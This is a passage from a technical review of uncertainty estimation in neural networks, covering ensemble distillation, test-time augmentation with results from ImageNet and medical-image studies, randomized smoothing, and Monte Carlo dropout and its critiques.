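| CIFAR-10 / LSUN | 91.3 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-100 / LSUN | 75.6 | 88.4 | 73.8 | 83.8 | 86.5 |
| TinyImageNet / CIFAR-100 | 71.7 | 78.8 | 73.1 | 76.7 | 75.3 |

On both CIFAR collections, the student trained on the ensemble's average prediction was worse at this than an ordinary single network, even though it classified familiar images better. The Dirichlet student recovered between 29% and 70% of the ensemble's advantage.

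The right-hand column shows results with training images added from another collection. The added images help because networks disagree little on images they have trained on, and so those images give the student few examples of disagreement to learn from. In a simulation with points on three spirals, the Dirichlet student's estimates of epistemic uncertainty were low in some regions far from the data until Malinin and colleagues added a ring of distant points. *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation* (2020) notes that such inputs need no labels in its own version of the method, but somebody has to guess what unfamiliar inputs will look like. Part of the benefit comes from the extra images themselves, which raised the ordinary student's score on CIFAR-100 and LSUN from 73.8 to 80.6.

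The Dirichlet student was less successful at reproducing the ensemble's probabilities. On CIFAR-100, its expected calibration error was 0.049, compared with 0.093 for a single network and 0.012 for the ensemble. Its log loss was 1.14, barely better than the single network's 1.16 and much worse than the ensemble's 0.88. Malinin and colleagues suspect that the members' predictions often form shapes that no Dirichlet distribution fits, such as several separate clusters, and that the student then overestimates their spread.

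The method also fails to train when there are many classes. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, traced this to the loss, in which classes with probabilities near zero produce larger gradients than likely ones. With 1,000 classes, training fits the student almost entirely to the members' differences on classes that they all give almost no probability. Ryabinin and colleagues instead summarize the members' predictions for each input as a single Dirichlet distribution with the same average and a similar amount of disagreement, then train the student to match it with a loss that gives more weight to likely classes. This worked on ImageNet and on translation with 40,000 classes, where training with the original loss had not begun to converge. The students were more accurate than directly trained networks, and their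 uncertainty estimates were competitive with the ensemble's.

### Students that do not match their teachers

A student can be accurate without closely copying its teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured fidelity, the share of test images on which student and teacher give the same top answer. On CIFAR-100, with a five-network ensemble as the teacher, the best of many training recipes reached 86% fidelity. Some of that agreement would occur without distillation, because two classifiers that are each right on 90% of images must agree on at least 80%. Students distilled from a different ensemble often agreed with the teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

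Stanton and colleagues found that fidelity was low mainly because training from random weights did not find a close copy of the teacher, even when one was possible. The student's size was not the main obstacle, since fidelity was also low when student and teacher had the same architecture. Showing the student more images, or ones the teacher had not trained on, helped only slightly. A student with the same architecture as its single-network teacher agreed with it on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Agreement stayed low when they started the student from a mixture of 25% teacher weights and 75% random weights. With 37.5% teacher weights, it rose to nearly 100%, which showed that the student could copy its teacher almost perfectly.

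Whether low fidelity does harm depends on the teacher. In self-distillation, a student can outperform its teacher only by departing from it, and Stanton and colleagues found that accuracy fell as fidelity rose. But an ensemble is usually much better than its student, so copying it more closely tends to help. The student with the highest fidelity to an ensemble was not always the most accurate, but it was always the best calibrated. Anyone distilling an ensemble for its trustworthy probabilities should therefore measure fidelity as well as accuracy.

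Later results are mixed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) studied self-distillation on small data sets and found that students with higher fidelity gained more from distillation, though none fully matched their teacher. This differs from what Stanton and colleagues saw in self-distillation, perhaps because a student with little data has more to learn from its teacher. For language models on reasoning tasks, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between agreement with the teacher and performance. The correlation was negative on two sets of arithmetic problems.

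### Training where the members disagree

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*, wanted to show the student more disagreement among the ensemble's members without collecting other images. They altered each training image very slightly, in a direction that changed the output of one randomly chosen member. This tended to move the other members' outputs in different directions, so the ensemble disagreed much more than on the original image. Random noise of the kind engineers often add to images did not have this effect. Alterations designed to make the members wrong did increase disagreement, but produced worse students than ordinary distillation.

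Their student network has several subnetworks that share most of their weights, and each subnetwork copies one member of the ensemble. On CIFAR-100, the teacher's four networks had 146 million parameters in total, and the student had 37 million.

| | Accuracy (%) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of four | 82.5 | 0.661 |
| Student, trained on labels only | 80.3 | 0.755 |
| Student, ordinary distillation | 80.5 | 0.744 |
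| Student, altered images | 81.9 | 0.674 |

Measured by log loss, the student trained on altered images performed as well as an ensemble of about 3.3 separately trained networks, compared with 1.6 for a student trained by ordinary distillation. The student saves more memory than computation because each input still passes through all four of its subnetworks.

Nam and colleagues also tested the students under distribution shift, using CIFAR images damaged in 15 ways at five levels of severity. Students that had learned from altered images were better calibrated than the other students, and on CIFAR-100 they were about as well calibrated as the ensemble. This result may not hold for a student with a single output, which cannot represent disagreement among the ensemble's members. The language-model student of Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, kept 83%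 of its ensemble's improvement in loss, but this was measured on held-out text of the same kind as the training text. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still treat ensembles of separately trained networks as the standard for uncertainty estimates. They add that some single networks detect unfamiliar inputs about as well by measuring how far an input lies from the training data, and these networks don't need an ensemble to learn from.

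## Test-time augmentation for image classifiers, from 2012

Distillation reduces the compute needed to run an ensemble, but the ensemble's members still have to be trained. Test-time augmentation needs only one trained network. The user makes several altered copies of an input, called views, runs the network on each and averages the predictions. The views take the place of an ensemble's members. For a photograph, they might be crops, mirror images or slightly enlarged versions.

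### From ten crops to 150

The practice spread through the annual ImageNet contest, in which teams sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. AlexNet, the neural network that won in 2012, took 224×224-pixel crops of photographs resized to 256×256. To classify a photograph, it averaged its predictions for ten views: crops of the four corners and the centre, and the mirror image of each. It had been trained on random crops and mirror images of the same size, so the ten views closely resembled its training images.

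Later teams used more views. Howard (2013), in *Some Improvements on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based Image Classification*, took three squares from each photograph (left, centre and right for a wide one) to use the whole image, and cropped each square at three scales. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, used 144 views per photograph for GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 ImageNet classification challenge. They resized each photograph to four sizes and took three squares from each resized copy. From every square they made five crops and a shrunken copy of the whole square, then added mirror images of all six (4 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 144).

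The contest ranked teams by top-5 error, the share of photographs whose label is not among the network's five most probable classes. GoogLeNet's makers measured it for different numbers of crops and networks:

| Top-5 error (%) | 1 crop | 10 crops | 144 crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 10.07 | 9.15 | 7.89 |
| Seven networks | 8.09 | 7.62 | 6.67 |

Seven networks with one crop each were nearly as accurate as one network with 144 crops. They needed a twentieth of the computation per photograph, but seven times the training. The two methods remove some of the same errors. The extra crops alone gained 2.18 points and the extra networks alone gained 1.98, but together they gained 3.40, less than the sum of 4.16. Szegedy and colleagues also tried taking each class's highest probability over the crops, but averaging worked better.

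The runner-up in 2014 was VGG, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) describe in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. They mostly applied the network across the whole image and averaged its class scores over all positions, rather than using crops. The ordinary (top-1) error of their deepest network was 25.5% at one image size and 24.8% when they averaged over three sizes. Using 150 crops instead gave 24.6%, and combining both gave 24.4%. Simonyan and Zisserman doubted that the crops were worth the extra computing time.

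Other networks gained similar amounts. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (2016) reports a top-1 error for DenseNet-121 of 25.0% with one crop and 23.6% with ten. *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition* (2014) reports that using 96 views instead of ten lowered the top-5 error from 10.95% to 9.36%.

Averaging accounts for only part of the gain. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports a top-1 error of 21.4% for a 152-layer ResNet with ten crops, and 19.4% when averaged over five image sizes. The same design had an error of 23.0% with a single 224-pixel crop and 21.3% with a single 320-pixel crop. One larger crop was therefore as good as ten small ones, and took about twice the computation of one small crop. The larger crop covers more of the photograph in more detail, which probably also explains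 some of the benefit of using many crops.

Averaging over only a few views remains common where computation is scarce. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024), an attempt to train a classifier of small photographs as fast as possible, averages over six views: the image, two copies shifted diagonally by one pixel, and the mirror images of all three. The two unshifted views get a weight of 0.25 each, and the other four get 0.125 each. More views raised accuracy further, but they took more time than they could save in training.

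### What the average removes

Write f(x) for the network's predicted probabilities on an image x, and a₁ to a_M for the alterations. The combined prediction is

p(x) = [f(a₁(x)) + f(a₂(x)) + … + f(a_M(x))] / M

Averaging makes the prediction depend less on things that should not matter, such as the exact position of a dog in the photograph. For some sets of alterations, it removes this dependence completely. The set has to be a group, meaning that applying any two alterations in succession gives one in the set, and each can be undone by one in the set. "Leave unchanged" and "mirror" form a group, and so do the rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

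To prove this, let h be any alteration in the group. The views of the altered image h(x) are g(h(x)), with g running through the group. Applying h and then each g produces every alteration in the group exactly once, so h(x) has the same views as x in a different order. The sum is therefore the same, and p(h(x)) = p(x). If a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph and 0.6 for its mirror image, the average is 0.75 for both.

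Crops and small rotations do not form a group. Suppose the views are an image turned by −15, 0 and 15 degrees. If someone turns the image by 15 degrees beforehand, the views are at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. Only two of the three match the original views, so the prediction can still change.

An invariant prediction can still be wrong, because averaging doesn't correct an error that occurs in every view, such as classifying a wolf as a dog. Invariance also does harm when the alteration changes the correct label, as when averaging over half-turns forces the same prediction for a 6 and a 9.

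As in any ensemble, the log loss and Brier score of the averaged prediction are no worse than the mean of the views' scores. But they can still be worse than the scores for the unaltered image, which is the prediction the user wants to beat. Suppose the network gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on the unaltered image and 0.3 on each of four altered ones. The average is 0.42, with a log loss of 0.87. This is better than the five views' mean log loss of 0.98 but far worse than the unaltered image's 0.11.

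Test-time augmentation does no such harm on average if the altered images are just as likely to occur in use as the originals and have the same labels. The network's expected loss is then the same on every view, so the expected loss of the averaged prediction can be no higher than that of a single prediction. Mirror images of animal photographs come close to meeting this condition, but blurred or strongly rotated images usually do not. Even under this condition, averaging can lower accuracy.

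### Labels that change for the worse

Contest teams reported only the net gain in accuracy. In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) separately counted the wrong predictions that averaging corrected and the correct ones it made wrong. They tested four pretrained networks on ImageNet and on Flowers-102, which contains photographs of 102 kinds of flower. Their standard set had 30 views: five crops, each with and without mirroring, at the original size and enlarged by 4% and 10%. An expanded set had 128 views, including changes in contrast, blur and shear.

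| Accuracy (%), 30 views | ImageNet: one view / average / learned weights | Flowers-102: one view / average / learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 71.4 / 72.7 / 72.4 | 90.3 / 90.5 / 92.6 |
| InceptionV3 | 69.7 / 72.5 / 72.8 | 89.3 / 90.1 / 91.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.4 / 71.0 / 71.1 | 89.8 / 90.2 / 91.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8 / 76.9 / 76.8 | 91.7 / 92.0 / 92.0 |

The plain average improved every network on both datasets. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, however, a little over a third of the labels it changed were wrong afterwards. The net gain was 1.7 points, so averaging must have corrected the labels of between three and four photographs in every hundred and turned about two correct labels into wrong ones.

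Many of the spoiled predictions involve crops. A crop makes a small object fill more of the picture, so averaging over crops favours small or off-centre objects. For a photograph labelled "palace", the prediction changed to "dome", and similar conflicts arise where a plate holds guacamole or a piano stands next to a trombone. Whether the change counts as a correction or an error depends on which object the label names. Enlargement can also confuse classes that differ in size or in a single detail. Leatherback turtles differ from terrapins partly in scale, and an Egyptian cat's fur looks like a tabby's in close-up.

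On Flowers-102, test-time augmentation helped most with roses, because their petals have a recognizable texture in almost any crop. It hurt most with bougainvilleas, probably because many crops leave out the white stamen in the middle.

Some views are therefore more useful than others, and Shanmugam and colleagues learned non-negative weights for them by minimising log loss on labelled images. One version has one weight per view, and the other has one for each combination of view and class. The second version needs more labelled images, and their procedure chose it only for Flowers-102. On ImageNet, the learned weights for views enlarged by 10% were zero.

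With the standard views, learned weights did no better than the plain average on ImageNet, but they raised accuracy by up to two points on Flowers-102. Part of that gain may arise because separate weights for each class can make the network favour some classes over others, which could raise accuracy even with a single view.

Learned weights helped more reliably with the expanded set, where plain averaging was riskier. On CIFAR-100, plain averaging over 128 views lowered accuracy from 74.4% to 73.4%, and learned weights did not fix this. On ImageNet, learned weights beat the plain average for all four networks, by 0.2 to 0.8 points. They can also save computation, because the user can skip views with a weight of zero. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, only 37 of the 128 views had a nonzero weight.

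### Views unlike the training images

Medeiros (2026), *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, reports much larger losses. The experiments used 28×28-pixel medical images from three MedMNIST collections: tissue samples (PathMNIST), skin lesions (DermaMNIST) and blood cells (BloodMNIST). Medeiros trained four models on unaltered images. Each test view combined random flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees, crops, colour changes and blur. The table compares accuracy on the unaltered image with accuracy after averaging over 50 views.

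| Accuracy (%), unaltered → 50 views | PathMNIST | DermaMNIST | BloodMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 51.3 → 46.0 | 67.3 → 66.9 | 74.7 → 67.1 |
| Two-layer network | 50.4 → 49.9 | 68.4 → 68.4 | 79.5 → 70.7 |
| Small convolutional network | 88.1 → 59.6 | 75.7 → 73.2 | 94.5 → 79.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 87.0 → 55.4 | 74.2 → 75.8 | 95.7 → 85.7 |

Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 cases, although in three of them by less than one point. The largest fall was 31.6 points.

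The paper's curves mostly show the harm shrinking as the number of views grows, although Medeiros writes in the abstract that it increases. On PathMNIST, ResNet-18 lost about 43 points of accuracy with one altered view in place of the original and 31.6 points with 50 views. The small convolutional network lost 37.0 points with one view and 28.6 with 50. Averaging reduced the effect of random differences between views. If those differences had been the only problem, accuracy would have returned to its original level as the number of views grew. It stayed far below, so most of the loss is a bias that the alterations cause in all views alike.

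The main experiments also left the original image out of the average. Adding it to a single altered view reduced the small network's loss on PathMNIST from 37.0 points to 8.6. Adding it to ten or more views helped much less, because the original makes up at most one eleventh of the average.

Medeiros attributes the losses mainly to batch normalization, a layer that rescales a network's internal signals by their mean and spread. After training, the layer uses means and spreads recorded during training, which here came only from unaltered images. With ten views on BloodMNIST, recalculating them from altered test images and including the original image reduced ResNet-18's loss to 1.3 points, compared with 7.2 when the original was included without recalculating. But on PathMNIST the same step made the results worse. The linear model and the two-layer network have no batch normalization, and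 they still lost 7.7 and 8.8 points on BloodMNIST. A more general explanation that fits all of these results is that the models were not trained on altered images, and at 28×28 pixels even a mild rotation or crop changes much of the image.

Medeiros tested flips, rotations and crops together, so the experiments cannot show which of them did the damage. Flips only rearrange pixels, while small rotations and crops also require interpolating new ones. Changes of colour and blur alone did less damage, leaving ResNet-18 at 90.1% on BloodMNIST with 25 views, compared with 88.1% for flips, rotations and crops. Medeiros reports no error bars, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance.

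These results are consistent with the ImageNet contests, where teams averaged predictions over the same kinds of crops and mirror images they had trained on. Views unlike the training images can also help. The expanded set improved the ImageNet accuracy of Shanmugam and colleagues' networks, which had been trained only with flips and crops. Anyone using test-time augmentation should compare its accuracy with that of predictions from the unaltered image, using held-out images like those the model will classify.

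### Effects on calibration

Averaging over views, like averaging over networks, can improve or worsen calibration. In Medeiros's experiments, expected calibration error fell from 0.196 to 0.039 for ResNet-18 on skin lesions but rose from 0.011 to 0.136 for the small convolutional network on blood cells.

In *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026) tried to make the first outcome more likely by learning the weights. Hospitals often buy diagnostic software that returns a probability but gives no access to the network inside. Le and colleagues simulated this with their own networks, which detected blood clots in the lungs or bleeding in the skull from CT scans. They made 18 altered versions of each scan by applying six changes, such as rotation, noise and motion blur, at three strengths each.

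The DualTTA method learns a weight for each altered scan, then mixes the weighted average of their predictions with the prediction for the original scan. The mixing can change the original diagnosis only if the average is more confident than the original prediction by over 0.10.

| Expected calibration error | Lung clots | Bleeding in the skull |
|---|---|---|
| Original scan only | 0.239 | 0.051 |
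| Plain average | 0.161 | 0.058 |
| Highest probability per class | 0.336 | 0.229 |
| DualTTA | 0.109 | 0.029 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.242 | 0.032 |
| Three networks, averaged | 0.224 | 0.031 |

Temperature scaling divides the logits by one number that the user fits on held-out data. For bleeding, it did about as well as DualTTA, and it needed no altered scans. Le and colleagues class it among the methods that need access to the network. But when there are only two possible answers, the user can calculate the difference between the logits from the probability, so temperature scaling would also work on a black box.

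The improvement for lung clots is larger but less useful than it looks. The network could hardly distinguish patients with clots from those without. It gave a random patient with a clot a higher probability than a random patient without one only 65% of the time, and learned weights did not improve this. About 24% of the scans showed a clot. Predicting 24% for everyone would give a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of 0.24 × 0.76 ≈ 0.182, using the one-class version that the paper's figures imply. DualTTA scored 0.185, and the original scan alone scored 0.231. So DualTTA corrected much of the network's miscalibration without making it informative about individual patients.

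### Smaller prediction sets

Test-time augmentation can improve probabilities that accuracy and calibration error don't measure. A conformal classifier returns a set of labels instead of one, and guarantees that the set contains the right label with a chosen probability, say 95%. In a simplified version, each label's score is the total probability of the labels ranked above it. The user calculates the true label's score for many held-out images and picks a threshold that 95% of these scores fall below. For a new image, the set contains every label with a score below the threshold. If the network predicts cat 60%, fox 25%, dog 10% and wolf 5%, the scores are 0, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.95, and a threshold of 0.9 gives the set cat, fox and dog.

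The guarantee holds however poor the network is, but a poor network needs large sets to meet it. In *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that mirroring the photographs changed the size of the set for 75% of ImageNet images when the guarantee was 99%. They averaged the network's predictions over 12 alterations of each image, with learned weights, before calculating the scores. This shrank the average set for ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 37.8 labels to 31.2 at a 99% guarantee, and from 5.6 to 4.9 at 95%.

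The sets shrank because averaging moved the true label up the ranking even when the network had given it a low probability, for instance from 200th place to 100th. Such a move leaves accuracy unchanged but removes many wrong labels from the set. To keep the guarantee, Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues learned the weights from different images than those used to set the threshold. The guarantee also requires new images to come from the same source as the held-out ones. On deliberately damaged photographs, where the guarantee no longer applies, averaging made the sets 14% smaller on average, and they contained the true label as often as without it.

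### Randomized smoothing

Averaging over views usually gives no guarantee about any particular image, but randomized smoothing is an exception. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a tight guarantee for it against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed very slightly to make a network fail. The views are copies of the image in which every pixel value has random noise added, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the network predicts most often for such copies.

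Let p_A be the probability that the network predicts the leading label A on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Then no change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the smoothed prediction. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of squared changes over all pixel values.

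The proof finds the bound by considering the worst-case network. Changing the image by an amount d shifts all its noisy copies by d. Among all networks that predict A with probability p_A before the shift, the one whose probability of A falls most has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift. For that network, the probability of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). By the same argument, the probability of B can rise at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). These two values are equal when d = R, so A remains more probable than B for any smaller change, whatever the network.

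With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, R is 0.64. An attacker can change one colour value of one pixel by 0.64 without changing the predicted class. If the same change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image, each value changes by less than half a step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so users estimate it from noisy copies of the image and use a cautious lower limit in its place. If all of 1,000 copies get the label A, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.993, which limits R to about 1.23 at σ = 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous copies, R can reach about 1.91. More noise allows a larger radius but hides detail and makes the network less accurate. Training on noisy images reduces this loss of accuracy, for the same reason that training on crops makes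 averaging over crops work. The guarantee is only that the label will not change within the radius, so a wrong label can have a large radius too.

### Disagreement between views

The spread of the predictions over the views measures how sensitive the network is to the chosen alterations of one image. A large spread can be a useful warning: if shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes the label, the network's confidence in either label deserves little trust.

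Researchers have used this spread to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, but the spread can change when that uncertainty does not. For example, training with more mirror images can make a network's predictions for a photograph and its mirror image agree without making the outcome any less random. The spread also depends on which alterations the user chooses, and stronger ones usually increase it.

Test-time augmentation has a more serious limitation as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. All views pass through the same weights, so anything the network has failed to learn affects all of them. A network trained only on cats and dogs may label every crop of a lorry "dog" with high confidence. If a network's design makes it exactly invariant to the alterations, the views agree on every image, familiar or not. Separately trained networks have different weights, so they can disagree about the lorry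 even when each is consistent across its own views.

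## Monte Carlo dropout, from 2015

Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through one network many times, switching off a different random set of units in each pass. Test-time augmentation instead changes the input and leaves the network unchanged.

Geoffrey Hinton's group introduced dropout in 2012 as a training method to reduce overfitting. For each training example, the software switches off each unit with a fixed probability, the dropout rate, so no unit can rely on particular others. A layer of 50 units has 2⁵⁰ possible on-off patterns, so training fits a huge number of subnetworks that share their weights. To make predictions, people normally switch all units on and shrink the weights to compensate, which approximates the average of the subnetworks' predictions in one pass.

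Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on at prediction time. The user runs T passes and treats them as the members of an ensemble. For regression, with outputs ŷ₁ to ŷ_T and average ȳ,

prediction = ȳ

variance ≈ 1/τ + average of (ŷₜ − ȳ)²

where 1/τ is the variance of the noise in the outcomes. Suppose five passes value a flat at 280, 290, 300, 310 and 320 thousand euros. The prediction is 300 and the passes' variance is 200. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20, the total variance is 600, which is a standard deviation of about 24 thousand euros.

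For classification, the user averages the probabilities from the T passes. With two classes, if pass t gives the first class a probability of pₜ and the average is p̄, the total variance splits exactly:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₜ(1 − pₜ) + average of (pₜ − p̄)²

The first term on the right serves as the aleatoric part, and the second, the disagreement between passes, serves as the epistemic part. The 2026 paper *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* uses the second term this way.

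### The Bayesian reading

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the network's weights, and updates it with the training data to get a posterior. A prediction is then an average over all possible weights, in proportion to their posterior probability. Nobody can calculate this for a network of realistic size. Variational inference therefore picks a simpler distribution q and adjusts it to make its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior, a measure of mismatch, as small as possible. This amounts to minimizing

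expected log loss on the training data, with weights drawn from q + KL divergence of q from the prior

Gal and Ghahramani define q by taking a trained weight matrix M for each layer and setting random columns to zero, which has the same effect as switching off the units that feed into them. Drawing one random mask per training example gives an estimate of the first term. They approximate the second term with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. On this account, anyone who trains with dropout and weight decay is already doing approximate Bayesian inference, and the posterior is that of a deep Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions.

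The argument covers networks of any depth, provided that dropout precedes every layer of weights and that the strength of the weight decay, λ, matches the prior and the noise. The match is given by τ = p·l²/(2Nλ), where p is the probability of keeping a unit, N is the number of training examples and l is a constant that sets the width of the prior. Users often ignore the first condition. Gal and Ghahramani's own digit classifier had dropout only before its last layer, so only that layer's weights counted as uncertain.

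### The original regression results

Gal and Ghahramani compared Monte Carlo dropout with two earlier approximations on ten regression data sets. The stronger of the two was probabilistic backpropagation (PBP). Dropout had a lower log loss than PBP on all ten data sets, and PBP had a lower RMSE only on the yacht data. For regression, log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability density at the true value.

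The right-hand column of the table is calculated from the published RMSEs. It gives the log loss of a forecaster whose predictions have the same RMSE as dropout's, but who puts an equally wide normal distribution around every prediction, with a standard deviation equal to that RMSE.

| Data set | RMSE: PBP / dropout | Log loss: PBP / dropout | Log loss with one fixed error bar |
|---|---|---|---|
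| Boston housing | 3.01 / 2.97 | 2.57 / 2.46 | 2.51 |
| Concrete strength | 5.67 / 5.23 | 3.16 / 3.04 | 3.07 |
| Energy efficiency | 1.80 / 1.66 | 2.04 / 1.99 | 1.93 |
| Power plant | 4.12 / 4.02 | 2.84 / 2.80 | 2.81 |
| Protein structure | 4.73 / 4.36 | 2.97 / 2.89 | 2.89 |
| Yacht | 1.02 / 1.11 | 1.63 / 1.55 | 1.52 |

The fixed error bar does about as well as dropout's variable ones, so these results show that the networks were accurate and that the noise level, which Gal and Ghahramani tuned on held-out data, was about right. They provide little evidence about whether the passes disagree most where the predictions are worst. The networks had 50 hidden units and dropout rates of 0.05 or 0.005, so a typical pass switched off two or three hidden units at the higher rate and none at the lower. Training choices mattered more than the difference between the methods. With a second hidden layer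 and ten times as much training, dropout's RMSE on the energy data fell from 1.66 to 0.47.

### Disagreement that does not shrink with more data

Ian Osband warned of the "dangers of dropout" in the title of a 2016 workshop paper. The main objection is that at a fixed dropout rate the passes can keep disagreeing however much data the network has seen. A network with a single weight w shows why. Let its output be w·x·z/p, where z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average output is w·x, and its variance is

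w²x²(1 − p)/p

The number of training examples does not appear, though it could still matter by changing w. Suppose the true relation is y = 2x plus noise, and p is 0.9. Apart from the noise, the expected squared error in dropout training is (2x − wx)² + w²x²/9, which is lowest at w = 1.8. With plenty of data, w therefore settles at 1.8, which makes the standard deviation 0.6 at x = 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and every training input is 1, exact Bayesian inference with a flat prior gives a standard deviation at that point of 0.03 after 1,000 examples and 0.001 after a million.

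Weight decay does not solve this. By the formula for τ, the decay should get weaker as N grows, which lets w rise slightly and makes the outputs vary more between passes. A wider layer does reduce the variance, by a factor of K if K units contribute equally to the output, but that reduction depends on the size of the network and not on the amount of data.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove a general version for networks of any design in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If the dropout rate and the penalty on the weights stay fixed, duplicating the whole data set any number of times leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged. They call the lemma "somewhat contrived", but it matters for a program that explores by trying actions it is unsure about, because such a program should explore less as it learns. Gal and Ghahramani's own experiment fits this.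 Their simulated agent chose each action with one random dropout pass and reached a given reward after 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for a standard method. It stopped improving after about 1,000 batches, which Gal and Ghahramani attribute to the random moves it was still making.

The formula also casts doubt on one of their more encouraging plots. They trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and extended the predictions well beyond the last date. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged, the predictions varied more between passes the further they went past that date. In the one-weight network, the variance grows with x² whether or not there are training data near x, so an increase far from zero need not reflect a lack of data there.

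### Learning the dropout rate

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that the rate should fall as data accumulate, and they thank Osband for discussions that led to the paper. Their method learns a rate r for each layer along with the weights. For a layer with K inputs and weight matrix M, the KL term is approximately

(l²/2)·(1 − r)·(sum of squared weights in M) − K·H(r)

where H(r) is the entropy of an on-off switch with probability r, which is highest at r = 0.5. Training divides this term by N. With few examples, the entropy pushes the rate towards 0.5. With many, the log loss on the data dominates and pushes the rate towards zero.

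Gradient descent cannot adjust r through an on/off switch, because the output changes in jumps. Gal and colleagues therefore replace the switch with a random number between 0 and 1 that is usually near 0 or 1 and changes smoothly with r.

They tested this on a straight line with added noise, using 10 to 10,000 examples. As the data grew, the disagreement between passes fell and the estimated noise approached its true value. The learned rates started near 0.5 and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4. Those rates are still high for fitting a line with two unknowns to 10,000 examples, though the network had three layers of 1,024 units. On nine standard regression data sets, the better version of the method had a lower log loss than hand-tuned dropout on four and a higher one on five. The clearer benefit is not having to train a large network repeatedly to find a good rate.

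Osband and colleagues reply that learned dropout rates improve the approximation in the limit of unlimited data, but that there is no guarantee of how fast it improves or how close it gets to exact Bayesian inference.

### Gaps in the training data

A useful estimate of epistemic uncertainty should also rise where training examples are missing. Foong et al. (2019) prove that Monte Carlo dropout cannot always do this in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. In some simple cases, such a network cannot fit two separate clusters of data confidently and also be less certain between them.

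The one-weight formula shows why, at least when dropout applies only to the hidden units. Each hidden unit with output h and outgoing weight w adds w²h²(1 − p)/p to the variance. For a ReLU unit, h is zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line, so h² is convex, and so is the sum of these terms. The variance between two clusters therefore can't exceed the larger of its values at the clusters, and is low if both of those values are low.

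This proof need not apply to deeper networks, but they may behave the same way. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) trained networks with two hidden layers on 15, 50 or 150 points from a wavy curve, leaving out the middle of the range. They fitted the same points with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled by a slower, more exact method. The error bars from both of these methods widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while those from Monte Carlo dropout had nearly the same width everywhere. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the data, the variance from Monte Carlo dropout stayed constant across the hole, although its errors there were large.

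Combining networks trained from different random starting weights produced wider error bars in the gap, and the result looked most like those of the two Bayesian methods when dropout was switched off. In this experiment, separate training runs provided the uncertainty estimate that dropout was meant to provide. The experiments covered only small artificial problems, mostly with a single dropout rate of 0.15, and Djupskås and colleagues ask for more experiments before anyone rejects the method.

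### What remains of the Bayesian claim

Two further papers question whether the Bayesian derivation holds. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) shows that the KL divergence in the original argument is undefined. KL divergence compares two distributions, and it is defined only if the second gives some probability to every event to which the first does. Dropout puts all its probability on a finite number of weight settings, and a bell-curve prior gives each of those settings a probability of zero.

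Gal and Ghahramani had suggested replacing each point with a very narrow bell curve, and Gal later suggested rounding the weights to a fine grid. Hron and colleagues, including Ghahramani, prove that both repairs lead to the same well-defined objective once one subtracts a term that grows without limit. Its gradients match those of the original, so training need not change. But the new objective loses a property that would let users optimize it to choose the prior, which may explain why they have had to tune the settings on held-out data. Whether minimizing the new objective approximates the posterior well remains open.

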